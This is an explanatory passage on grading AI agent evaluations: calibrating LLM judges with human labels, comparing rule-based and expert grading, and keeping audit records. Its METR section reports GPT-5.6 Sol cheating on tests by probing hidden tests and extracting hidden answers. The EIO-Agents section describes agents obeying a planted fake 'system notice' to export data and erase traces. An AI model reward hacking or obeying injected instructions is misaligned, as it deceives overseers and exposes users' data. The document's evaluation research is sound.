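The earlier runs don't need to have the same success rate as the new ones, so the shop can reuse old labels. But the judge must make errors at the same rates on both sets. If the new runs contain more confusing fraud cases and specificity falls to 0.70, the true rate is 50%, but the formula would still return 57%, with no sign of the error.

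Small errors matter more when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero as the judge gets closer to guessing. The formula can also return impossible answers. With these error rates, if the judge passed only 15% of runs, the formula would give a true success rate of −7%.

An evaluator with a fixed number of human labels can use them to grade directly or to calibrate an LLM judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares the two and finds that the calibrated judge gives a more precise estimate under some conditions.

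### When the sample depends on the judge's verdict

Evaluators sometimes label equal numbers of the judge's passes and fails to have enough of each to study. Suppose the managers label 50 of the judge's 600 passes and 50 of its 400 fails. They confirm 43 of the passes and overturn four of the fails, which makes 47 successes among the 100 labelled runs. But 47% is a biased estimate of the agent's success rate, because the judge's passes make up only half of the sample and 60% of all the runs.

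Each labelled pass represents 12 runs, and each labelled fail represents eight:

(43 × 12 + 4 × 8) / 1,000 ≈ 55%

The judge's error rates need the same weights, which lower its estimated specificity from 87% to 81%. ShellBench's labelled sample has a large share of safety fails, so it would need similar reweighting before error rates measured on it could describe the whole benchmark.

Weighting can't fix a sample that contains only runs on which the graders disagreed, because the runs on which they agreed had no chance of selection and none of the labels can represent them. Escalation rulings like DISCERN's can improve individual verdicts, but they can't replace a random sample for estimating how often the remaining verdicts are wrong.

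### How many human labels are needed

Evaluators often compare an LLM judge with experts on a convenient set of items, decide the agreement is high enough and then report only the judge's scores. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes treating the human labels as the main data and the judge's verdicts as supporting information. The judge grades every item, and people grade a sample in which each item's probability of selection is known.

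Kim uses a "doubly robust" estimator, which remains valid if either the selection probabilities or the predictions of human verdicts are right. The evaluator knows the selection probabilities because they set them, so poor predictions from the judge make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Suppose an evaluator would need n* human labels without a judge. With N judge verdicts, Kim's formula gives the number of human labels needed for the same precision as

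n = n* × N × (1 − ρ²) / (N − n* × ρ²)

If the evaluator would need 200 labels without a judge, the formula gives these numbers, rounded up:

| ρ² | Judge verdicts | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | 200 |
| 0.30 | 2,000 | 145 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 93 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 0.70 | unlimited | 60 |

Adding judge verdicts can't reduce the number of human labels needed below n* × (1 − ρ²). At a ρ² of 0.70, going from 2,000 judge verdicts to an unlimited number saves only five human labels. For the shop, 100 human labels and 1,000 verdicts from the fairly good judge are about as informative as 186 human labels alone.

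The evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study before choosing the sample size. If the pilot estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 labels for each condition and measure, so a shop comparing two versions of its agent on one measure would need at least 60.

The judge may be reliable on some questions and poor on others. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between experts and models on empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects. Labelling more items where the judge is weaker can save effort. In one of Kim's examples, with 500 items at a ρ² of 0.8 and 500 at 0.3, the most efficient design needs 94 labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would need about 101 by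 the same formula. The saving is modest, reaching only 12.9% in Kim's comparisons even when the second group's ρ² is 0.1.

### Modelling why the judge differs from people

A single correction doesn't show whether the judge is too generous to every agent or only to some. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes regression models that estimate the results of an evaluation and the graders' biases together. For two versions of the refund agent, such a model might be

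log-odds of a pass = b₀ + b₁ × (model grader) + b₂ × (version B) + b₃ × (model grader and version B)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so the same b₁ can change different pass rates by different amounts. A b₁ of 0.5 would raise a 50% pass rate to 62%, but a 90% pass rate only to 94%. b₂ is the difference between the versions when people grade them, and b₃ is how much more the judge's grades favour version B than people's grades do. If b₃ is large, the judge's comparison of the two versions is unreliable, even if its average verdict is close to people's.

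UK AISI uses Bayesian versions of these models, which give a range of possible values for each term, with their probabilities. The same approach works for scores on a scale and for counts of mistakes. But if managers graded only version A and the judge graded only version B, no regression could separate lenient grading by the judge from a real improvement in the agent.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a method called Bridge, which corrects the judge's score for each item. It assumes that people's verdicts reflect a hidden score, Z_h, and that the judge's score is a distorted version of it:

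Z_judge = b × Z_h + c × X

X describes features that may affect the judge differently from people, such as the length of a message. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Z_judge is the log-odds that the judge passes the run. An evaluator can calculate this from the judge's output probabilities or estimate it by asking the judge several times. A small set of human labels is then enough to estimate b and c and predict how people would grade the other runs.

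Suppose the judge gives a run with a long closing message an 80% chance of passing, which is a log-odds of 1.39. If b is 1, long messages add 0.70 to the judge's score, and people's verdicts need no other adjustment, then Z_h is 1.39 − 0.70 = 0.69, or a 67% chance that a person would pass the run. Bridge can also test whether the length effect is larger than chance would explain. The length effect is the difference between the judge's preference for long messages and people's, so if people like them as much as the judge does, Bridge won't remove that preference.

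Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two collections of model answers. The corrected scores agreed better with human ratings, and a simple version with no information about length or style also improved the judges' predictions. However, Bridge can correct only for differences reflected in the judge's score or the chosen features, so it can't correct for a late identity check if the judge isn't given the tool log and the features leave out the order of the steps.

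## The same runs graded by different methods

An evaluator who corrects a judge's scores to match people's treats every difference as the judge's error. Often the judge is wrong, for example when it misses a line in the tool log. But the judge and the people may also be using different definitions of success, as the shop's managers were with the refund run. Three published comparisons kept the runs the same and changed only the grading, so they give some idea of how much each problem matters.

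### Web agents: experts, rules and judges

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,302 runs of web agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The agents ran on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their tasks included shopping, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Six researchers who study web agents read the screenshots, the actions and the agents' reasoning, and answered for each run, "Was the sequence of actions successful in achieving the goal?" The paper compares their answers with the grades from the benchmarks' own rules and from 12 model judges.

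They report recall, which is another name for sensitivity, and precision:

Precision = true successes that the grader passes ÷ all runs that the grader passes

On the 1,106 runs set aside for testing, the rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. A judge built on Qwen2.5-VL had the highest recall, 89.8%, but a precision of only 64.3%. For the rules and the GPT-4o judge, the percentages work out to these counts:

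| | Benchmarks' rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| True successes passed | 165 | 245 |
| False passes | 32 | 106 |
| False fails | 130 | 50 |
| True failures failed | 779 | 705 |

The rules made 162 mistakes, mostly by failing successful runs, and the judge made 156, mostly by passing failed ones. The agents' overall success rate was 27% by the experts' grading, 18% by the rules and 32% by the judge. Lù and colleagues care most about precision, because developers often train agents on the runs that a grader passes. With this judge, about three in ten of those training examples would be failures.

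The errors also affected some agents more than others. The experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 31.3% of runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 22.3%. The rules reversed that order, giving the GPT-4o agent 16.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 19.5%. The judge kept the experts' order but overrated the GPT-4o agent by four points and the Qwen2.5-VL agent by more than nine, so subtracting the same number from every agent's score would not have corrected the errors.

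### Why the rules and the judges went wrong

Many of the rules were too narrow. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule failed the answer because it accepted only the park's name. A looser rule would fix this error. The rules passed 34 of 37 successes on WorkArena's basic office tasks but only 20 of 52 on the longer tasks in WorkArena++, which probably allow more ways to finish.

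The judges tended to believe the agent. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed it had. A third put a box of cereal in the cart when the user had asked it to buy one, and the judge wrote that the agent had "purchased" it. All three are grader errors, since the instructions were clear.

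Giving the judge more evidence did not reliably help. A judge built on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1% with the screenshot and a text description of the page's structure. The difference could be due to chance.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be cases where experts would also disagree. Lù and colleagues had a second expert grade the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. Across all four agents' WebArena test runs, the GPT-4o judge agreed with the experts about 81% of the time, and the rules agreed with the experts about 77% of the time. The judge was clearly worse than a second expert, but its 81% should be compared with the experts' 89% rather than with perfect agreement.

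### The question about side effects

The experts also answered a separate question: "Did the agent perform unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects?" An agent that bought several irrelevant products when the user wanted a single item would get a "yes", whether or not it completed the task.

The experts marked 72 of the 1,106 test runs "yes". The GPT-4o judge marked roughly 860 "yes", including 66 of the experts' 72. The most precise judge on this question was right about only 14% of the runs it marked "yes", and it missed more than half of the experts' 72.

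The wording of the side-effects question is a more plausible cause of the disagreement than the GPT-4o judge misreading hundreds of runs this badly. Misreading seems unlikely because, when asked whether the agent had gone in circles without making progress, the same judge was right about 80% of the runs it flagged and found 97% of the experts' cases. Almost any unneeded click "could" have a side effect, and the side-effects question sets no threshold. The experts may have reserved "yes" for actions with a real risk of harm, while the judge applied the wording literally. Lù and colleagues report agreement between experts only for success, so it is hard to tell whether a second expert would have applied the same threshold.

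Neither question would catch the late identity check in the refund run, because the agent achieved the goal and the check was necessary. The shop would have to ask separately whether the agent followed its policy.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better. RECLAIM's auditor, a newer model, reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the GPT-4o judge here. But it could also run code and it graded very different tasks, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of a better model. People still seem to have an advantage where no answer key exists. In a November 2026 METR test, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

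### Code changes: tests and maintainers

Graders of code can disagree even when the tests work as intended. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers came from three projects that the benchmark covers. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

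METR counted any change that failed the tests as one that the maintainers would also reject. On average, the share of changes that the maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points below the agents' test scores. Some of that gap could come from the maintainers, who may be stricter in a study than at work, or simply inconsistent. METR therefore also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so even work that was good enough in real life would score about 68% in this study. METR adjusted for this by division:

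adjusted rate = share of AI changes accepted ÷ 0.68

An agent with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the average gap was 24.2 points, so roughly a third of the original gap came from how these maintainers judged code in general.

The adjustment assumes that the maintainers rejected good AI changes as often as good human ones. The 68% is also based on only 47 changes, so its Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 15 points at 54% and about 29 points at 80%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the merged changes, in which case 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is somewhat too large. None of this seems enough to eliminate the gap.

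### Which rejections were the tests' fault

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which helps separate test errors from differences in standards. If a change did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, the tests missed a fault they were meant to catch. If the code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, the tests correctly passed it, because they were meant to check only whether it worked. The maintainer was also right to reject it, because other people have to read and maintain that code for years.

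The choice of grader affects how much progress one sees between models. Claude Opus 4's merge rate, the share of its changes that were accepted, was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Its test score was clearly higher, because it passed the tests on many tasks where the older model had failed them. Its changes on those tasks fell short only on quality.

The gap does not seem to come from maintainers rejecting changes over small details. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and METR repeated the analysis, counting a change as a pass if it was at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human changes met that lower bar, but the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

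METR also included 31 changes that had failed the tests, to check whether the tests were rejecting valid work. The maintainers found a valid change for only one of the 27 tasks involved. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, which found faulty tests in at least 16% of the benchmark, because with so few tasks the true share of such cases could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The maintainers also rejected a third of the human changes, so they may have rejected some valid AI changes too.

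METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code. Better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use, and they covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models. METR found some evidence that the gap was growing, by an estimated 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5 points). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the growth was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

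### GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one set of runs

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ended up with three very different answers. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model has an even chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon that corresponds to this curve:

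P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert takes to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

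| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails without cheating three times and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (3 of 10), 50% if those runs are left out (3 of 6) and 70% if cheating counts as success (7 of 10). Twenty hours is therefore above the model's horizon by the first method, exactly at it by the second and below it by the third.

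A few long tasks strongly influence the result. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

How cheating is scored also changes how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, at 11.3 hours the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. A single scoring rule would also affect some models more than others, because they cheat at different rates. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, as IT Brew's *This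 AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports.

### Finding the cheating

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. The human review matters because the automatic methods raise many false alarms, so many in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that METR used these methods only to narrow down what people had to read.

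Reviewers at this stage can make ordinary grading errors, such as missing a well-hidden exploit or mistaking a legitimate shortcut for a forbidden one. Better detection would reduce both, but some cases stay unclear even when the reviewers know exactly what happened. In one of METR's earlier tasks, agents often wrote code to try to read the answers to a set of programming problems. METR counted this as reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored), but acknowledged that it may not really be cheating, since the answers were not there to read.

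The task may also contribute to reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking on programming problems, found much higher rates on ambiguous problems. For some of these, the tests arbitrarily accepted only one of several valid outputs, so an agent could hardly pass without tampering with the tests or copying their answers. METR thinks the wording of its own prompts and tasks can also affect cheating rates.

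### What better detection would not settle

Suppose METR could identify every instance of cheating without error. It would still have three numbers, because they answer different questions.

Counting cheating runs as failures estimates how long a task the model completes within the rules in practice. This is useful to someone who needs the software written, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the exploit had not been available. Leaving out the cheating runs is one way to estimate that ability, but it works only if those runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. Counting cheating runs as successes estimates how often the model can pass by any means. That could matter to someone who relies on automatic tests to keep a model in check, but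 it is a poor measure of how much work the model can do.

Statistical choices can also change a horizon, but evaluators have better ways to settle those. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it had fitted its curves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. For these systems, tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take about 2, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new estimates predicted results held back from the fitting better than the old ones did. Evaluators cannot use such a test to decide whether extracting the answer from hidden source code counts as completing a task.

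METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR has since moved towards tasks for which success is harder to define. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's measurements from November, which included new tasks that were longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Another laboratory with different needs might have found some of them useful.

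## Recording the evidence and version behind a verdict

Another laboratory can apply its own standard to a run only if someone has kept a record of the run. To re-grade the run, the laboratory needs the evidence and a working copy of the grader. To challenge a verdict, it needs the written standard, the evidence the grader relied on, and the grader's reasons. To re-run the agent, it needs the task, the environment, and the exact agent with its settings.

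### What each method has to store

| Method | What to store | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Test files or query, version of the answer key, container image and its hash, time limits | Nobody can tell a corrected key from a better agent |
| Human grader | Dated guidelines, evidence shown, the grader's role, the verdict before discussion, reasons | An error looks the same as a difference of judgement |
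| Statistical method | Result of every run, exclusions, stopping rule, analysis code and library versions, seed | Nobody can recalculate the rate or its interval |
| Model grader | Exact model version (snapshot), provider, full prompt and rubric, settings, raw reply | A change of judge looks like a change in the agent |
| Mixed scheme | Order of the graders, rule for combining them, each verdict, every overruled verdict and the reason | The final verdict hides which grader was wrong |

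A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so an outsider can use hashes to confirm that two container images are identical. But nobody can rebuild an image from its hash, so the evaluator has to keep the image as well.

The judge's raw reply is worth keeping because the program that extracts the verdict may misread it. Naming the judge also lets readers spot conflicts of interest. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on structural-engineering tasks and used GLM-5.2 to judge the conditions that fixed rules could not cover. GLM-5.2 also competed as an agent and came first in both groups of text tasks. Fixed rules decided most checks, so the overlap may have made little difference, but readers could not have noticed it if they had known only that the judge was "a language model".

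### The grading record for the refund run

Suppose the shop uses two fixed checks, a judge that reads the closing message, and a manager who settles disagreements. A complete record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Run 0417, 6 October 2026, task "double charge, $40", first and only attempt |
| Agent | Model version, instructions, tool versions and settings; container image and its hash |
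| Evidence | Server log of all calls, database before and after the run, closing message, and a hash of each |
| Standard | Refund policy, version 4; grading guidelines, version 3, dated 1 March 2026. A passed identity check must come before any refund, and the message must give five days |
| End-state check | Query version 2. One new refund of $40.00. **Pass** |
| Order check | Script version 5. Refund at call 2, passed identity check at call 3. **Fail** |
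| Judge | Dated model version and provider, prompt version 7, temperature 0, one attempt. Saw the complaint, policy and closing message. Raw reply: "The agent told the customer when the money will arrive. Pass." |
| Manager | Refunds manager, who read all the evidence before seeing the other verdicts. **Fail**: "Paid at call 2, checked identity at call 3. Promised the money today; policy is five days." |
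| Overruled verdict | The judge's pass on the message, because it did not compare the date with the policy |
| Combining rule | Fixed checks first, then the judge; a manager rules if any verdicts differ; every criterion must pass |
| Result | **Fail**. All graders returned a usable verdict |

Anyone who suspects a factual error can look up calls 2 and 3. If they instead think a wrong date should not fail a run, they disagree with version 3 of the guidelines and can re-grade the run under a different rule without disputing how anyone read the log. The record should also include the overruled pass, so the shop can track how often its judge misses a wrong date.

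### Evidence of what the agent did

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an open specification for establishing what each piece of evidence can support, since keeping all the evidence doesn't establish this. The specification breaks an evaluation into claims. Each claim states that the agent passed or failed on one defined behaviour, and cites evidence. Software then decides whether each claim counts as "proven", and whether the agent should pass, go to a person for review or be blocked from release.

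The specification separates evidence that can show what the agent did from evidence that only gives context. Applied to the refund run, it would work roughly like this:

| Item | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Receipt for the refund call | The agent issued the refund |
| Result of the identity check | The customer passed, provided that the claim also cites the agent's call |
| The word "today", quoted exactly from the closing message | The agent promised the money today |
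| The customer's complaint | Context: what the customer asked for |
| The refund policy | Context: what the agent should have done |

A customer's complaint can't show that the agent did anything, even if the customer writes "your agent has already refunded me". A malicious instruction in a user's message shows that someone attempted an attack, but not that the agent obeyed. The evidence must also be precise. A quotation of the agent's exact words is precise enough, but a pointer to a whole message only helps a reader find them.

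The source of a log matters too. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates test environments for agents, grades from a log kept by the simulated services the agent calls. An agent that describes sending an email but never sends it therefore gets no credit for the action.

Records like these can contain personal data. EIO-Agents stores the details of tool calls as hashes, and shortens and redacts quoted text. This protects customers but makes independent grading harder. If the shop published only a hash of the refund call's details, an outsider could not read the amount to check that it was $40.

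### When a claim counts as proven

Under Bousetouane's rule, a claim is proven only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Fixed code or an identified person decided it.
- It cites at least one precisely located piece of evidence of what the agent did.
- The check tests exactly the behaviour named in the claim or, if it tests something narrower, the result recurs in every re-run.

The main worked example is a 40-turn test of an agent that assesses loan applications. It produced 243 claims, of which code decided 59 and a jury of language models decided 184:

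| State of the claim | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass | 93 |
| Fail | 14 |
| Not applicable | 87 |
| Invalid, because the jury cited no admissible evidence | 49 |

More than a quarter of the jury's decisions were therefore unusable. In 43 of the 49 invalid decisions, the only support was a juror's quotation that appeared in no source for that part of the conversation. The other six relied only on the user's message.

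The failures and two gaps in the agent's safeguards led to 12 findings, eight from the jury and four from code. Only one of the 12 counted as proven. In the fifth turn, the user forwarded a fake "system notice" telling the agent to export data to an outside email address and then delete the address from its notes. The server's receipt showed that the agent made the call. The claim was that the agent obeyed an untrusted instruction. The check covered something narrower, but its result recurred in all five re-runs, so the software recommended blocking the agent.

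In another test, an agent that grades exams also carried out a planted instruction, but did not do so again in five re-runs. Both agents scored 49 out of 100, but the exam agent was only sent for review. The original incident stays in the record despite the re-runs.

Repeating a narrow check and getting the same result rules out a one-off event, but it doesn't make the check broader. If an agent exports data five times after reading a planted notice, it may be obeying the notice, or it may export data whatever the user writes. Running the same conversation without the notice would be a better way to tell. The refund run doesn't have this problem because the order check tests exactly what the policy requires, so one run is enough to prove the claim.

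### Should a model's verdict ever count as proof?

A jury of models can agree for bad reasons, so a unanimous verdict does not prove that a missing tool call took place. For example, across three test records, the jury made 77 invalid decisions, 70 of which relied only on quotations that appeared in no source. If such a decision could block a release, a developer might spend days looking for a fault that never occurred.

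But code and people also make mistakes, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and the disagreements among GDPval's experts show. Bousetouane accepts this and replies that "proven" means proven under the specification's rules, not necessarily true. That is a fair defence of the definition, but many readers of a release report will take "proven" in its ordinary sense. A label such as "decided by code, with direct evidence" would be harder to misread.

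The label also depends on what decided the claim, regardless of how often it makes mistakes. The shop's search for the words "five days" would fail a correct message that says "5 days". If whoever connected the search to EIO-Agents declared that it tests exactly whether the customer heard the right date, that false fail could count as proven, because the software accepts the declaration without checking it. A judge's verdict would never count as proven, even if the judge read the message correctly every time.

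The rule is most limiting when harm can only be found by reading the output. In a third test, of an agent for healthcare operations, all 68 claims that code decided were passes. The jury produced 30 of the 34 findings, including every finding about the agent's behaviour, so none of those was proven. The agent is still sent for review and can't be released until a person decides, so the main drawback is the reviewer's time. However, a reviewer in a hurry may approve the jury's verdicts without reading all 34 findings carefully, and those verdicts would then count as proven because a person had decided them.

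This arrangement seems reasonable for the shop before a release. The order check can block the agent on its own, and a manager can read the message about money "today" in a minute. The arrangement works less well for live conversations, because the customer may see a dangerous message before a manager does. For those conversations, the shop might let the judge stop the message immediately and have a manager review the decision afterwards.

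The rule also lets an agent pass without any proven claims, although a model's verdict alone can't block one. If the judge overlooks the word "today" and nothing else triggers a review, the false promise goes through. The rule therefore protects developers from false accusations more than it protects customers from missed faults.

### When the grader fails

A judge may time out or return a reply that a program can't read, and a log may go missing. These failures may reveal nothing about the agent, so a record needs more states than pass and fail.

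Suppose the judge passes 60 of 100 refund runs, fails 30 and returns nothing usable for the other ten. The pass rate depends on what the shop does with those ten:

| Treatment | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 of 90, or 67% |
| Count them as failures | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Give each one half a pass | 65 of 100, or 65% |
| Treat them as unknown | Between 60% and 70% |

Qin and colleagues use four states: pass, fail, inapplicable and unavailable. A check is inapplicable if the task does not call for it, and unavailable if the task calls for it but the result is missing, for example because the run timed out or a program could not read the output. They count unavailable results as failures. This prevents an agent from gaining by crashing before it leaves any evidence, but it can penalise an agent when the judge times out. They allow the judge up to three attempts, which should reduce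 this problem.

EIO-Agents instead leaves incomplete evidence, invalid evidence and grader errors out of the agent's score. This is fairer to the agent if these problems have nothing to do with its behaviour. But they may be more common on long transcripts, which hard tasks tend to produce, so excluding them could make an agent look better than it is. In the loan test, 14 of the 107 scored claims failed, or 13%. If the other 49 claims had received valid verdicts, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 9% to 40%.

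Giving half marks for a lost verdict records a verdict that no grader gave. The effect on the score grows with the judge's share of it. ClawEnvKit lets a judge decide up to 55% of the completion score on most tasks. Li and colleagues describe this cap as keeping most of every score deterministic, but when the judge decides 55%, fixed checks decide only 45%. At that limit, replacing a lost verdict with 0.5 could move the completion score by 27.5 points in either direction.

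The record should also include the cause of a failure, because graders' software can misidentify it. In the wargaming experiment, Epstein at first recorded two cases in which a judge refused to rule, but both were dropped connections that the software had misclassified. ClawEnvKit deliberately makes a quarter of the agent's tool calls fail, to test whether the agent recovers. The services keep a list of these errors. Without it, someone reading the log might think the environment was broken.

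An evaluator who regrades a run after a failed judge call should keep the failed attempt in the record and report how many runs still have no verdict. A judge that is allowed to answer "not sure" might not do so. Epstein gave a panel of judges this option, and they never used it in 1,511 rulings.

### Which formats are in use

No single format covers everything in the refund record. Inspect, a testing framework UK AISI published in 2024, is the most established of those compared here. Bousetouane lists it among the frameworks that already standardise how evaluators run and log tests. Evaluators can re-score (re-grade) a stored log only if it contains the evidence the new grader needs.

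Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe an open-source library for comparing language models with model judges. For each evaluation, it saves:

- the command that started it and the full configuration, including the judge's prompt and whether the judge saw the answers in both orders
- the versions of the main software libraries
- the judge's result for every comparison, as well as the totals

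JudgeArena's files suit the shop when it compares two versions of a message, because anyone can recalculate a win rate from the individual results. But JudgeArena compares written answers, so its files have nowhere to record a database or an identity check.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common way for agents built with different software to expose evidence to a grader. At each step, the agent's software returns the message the user sees, a list of tool calls, and notes explaining the agent's actions. The protocol can produce reports in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

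The current version records each tool call's name and arguments but not its result. For the refund run, a grader could see that the agent requested the identity check after the refund, but not whether the customer passed. The explanatory notes are weaker evidence still because they are the agent's own account of what it did, and in several cases they are only captured reasoning text joined together. Wattamwar and colleagues label the protocol experimental and say nobody has deployed it at scale outside their own testing.

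Epstein's proposal is not a file format but an "adjudication statement", a paragraph in which a study explains how an AI judge graded it. It has eight items:

1. how the judge reaches its rulings, how far it may depart from the rubric and whether it may abstain
2. the judge's exact version, provider and settings, and the software that calls it
3. the text of the rubric and the order of the items
4. how often different judges agree
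5. how much of the score, or of its variation, comes from the judge
6. who checked the judge's work by hand, and how often they disagreed with it
7. how many graded items each conclusion rests on
8. how often the judge changes its own verdicts when it grades the same items again

Most evaluators could fill in the first seven items from records they already keep, but the last requires a repeat run. The seventh is easy to overlook. The wargame finding that changed on every re-run rested on only 15 rulings, while one based on 190 stayed the same in three of four repeats. If the shop concludes that its agent mishandles fraud cases, readers should know whether it graded three such cases or 300.

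Epstein's own statement gives no exact model versions or temperatures, and no person checked the rulings. An exact repeat may therefore be impossible, as Epstein acknowledges, but readers can at least see this from the statement instead of having to guess.

| Format | What it mainly preserves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Logs of runs | Established framework |
| JudgeArena | Settings and results of model comparisons | Working open-source library, which its developers use in their own experiments |
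| Evaluation Context Protocol | Messages, tool calls and explanatory notes | Experimental software |
| EIO-Agents | Claims, evidence, proof status and release decision | Working software for a proposed standard, with the release still marked "candidate" |
| Adjudication statement | Description of the grading procedure | Proposal, which Epstein has applied to one study |

Bousetouane is affiliated with the company that maintains EIO-Agents, and that company's testing software produced the three test records. Bousetouane lists an independent implementation as a next step.

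### What a record cannot restore

Lushtaku and colleagues claim that their metadata makes every run fully reproducible. That is plausible, apart from small differences between machines, if anyone can download and keep the judge model's files. If the judge runs only on a provider's servers, the metadata records its name and settings, but nobody can repeat the run once the provider retires the model. For example, GPT-4o, which served as a judge for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and its multilingual version, is being retired.

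EIO-Agents can recreate a record byte for byte by recalculating the decision from stored evidence and jury verdicts, without asking the jury again. This makes tampering easy to detect. When Bousetouane changed one recommendation from "block" to "pass", three separate checks failed. But someone who invented a whole run could still derive a valid record from it, and the records do not yet carry signatures showing who produced them.

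After a judge model is no longer available, people can still read its old replies and compare its reasons with the evidence. They can also grade the stored runs themselves or use a new judge, but they can't find out how the old judge would have graded a new run.

Using a downloadable judge avoids much of this problem and may not reduce accuracy. Lushtaku and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with people's votes on a set of English comparisons. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which runs only on Google's service, both had a kappa of 0.17. That is low, but the researchers reached only about 0.2 when they graded 200 English and French comparisons themselves, so the subjectivity of the choices probably explains much of the disagreement.

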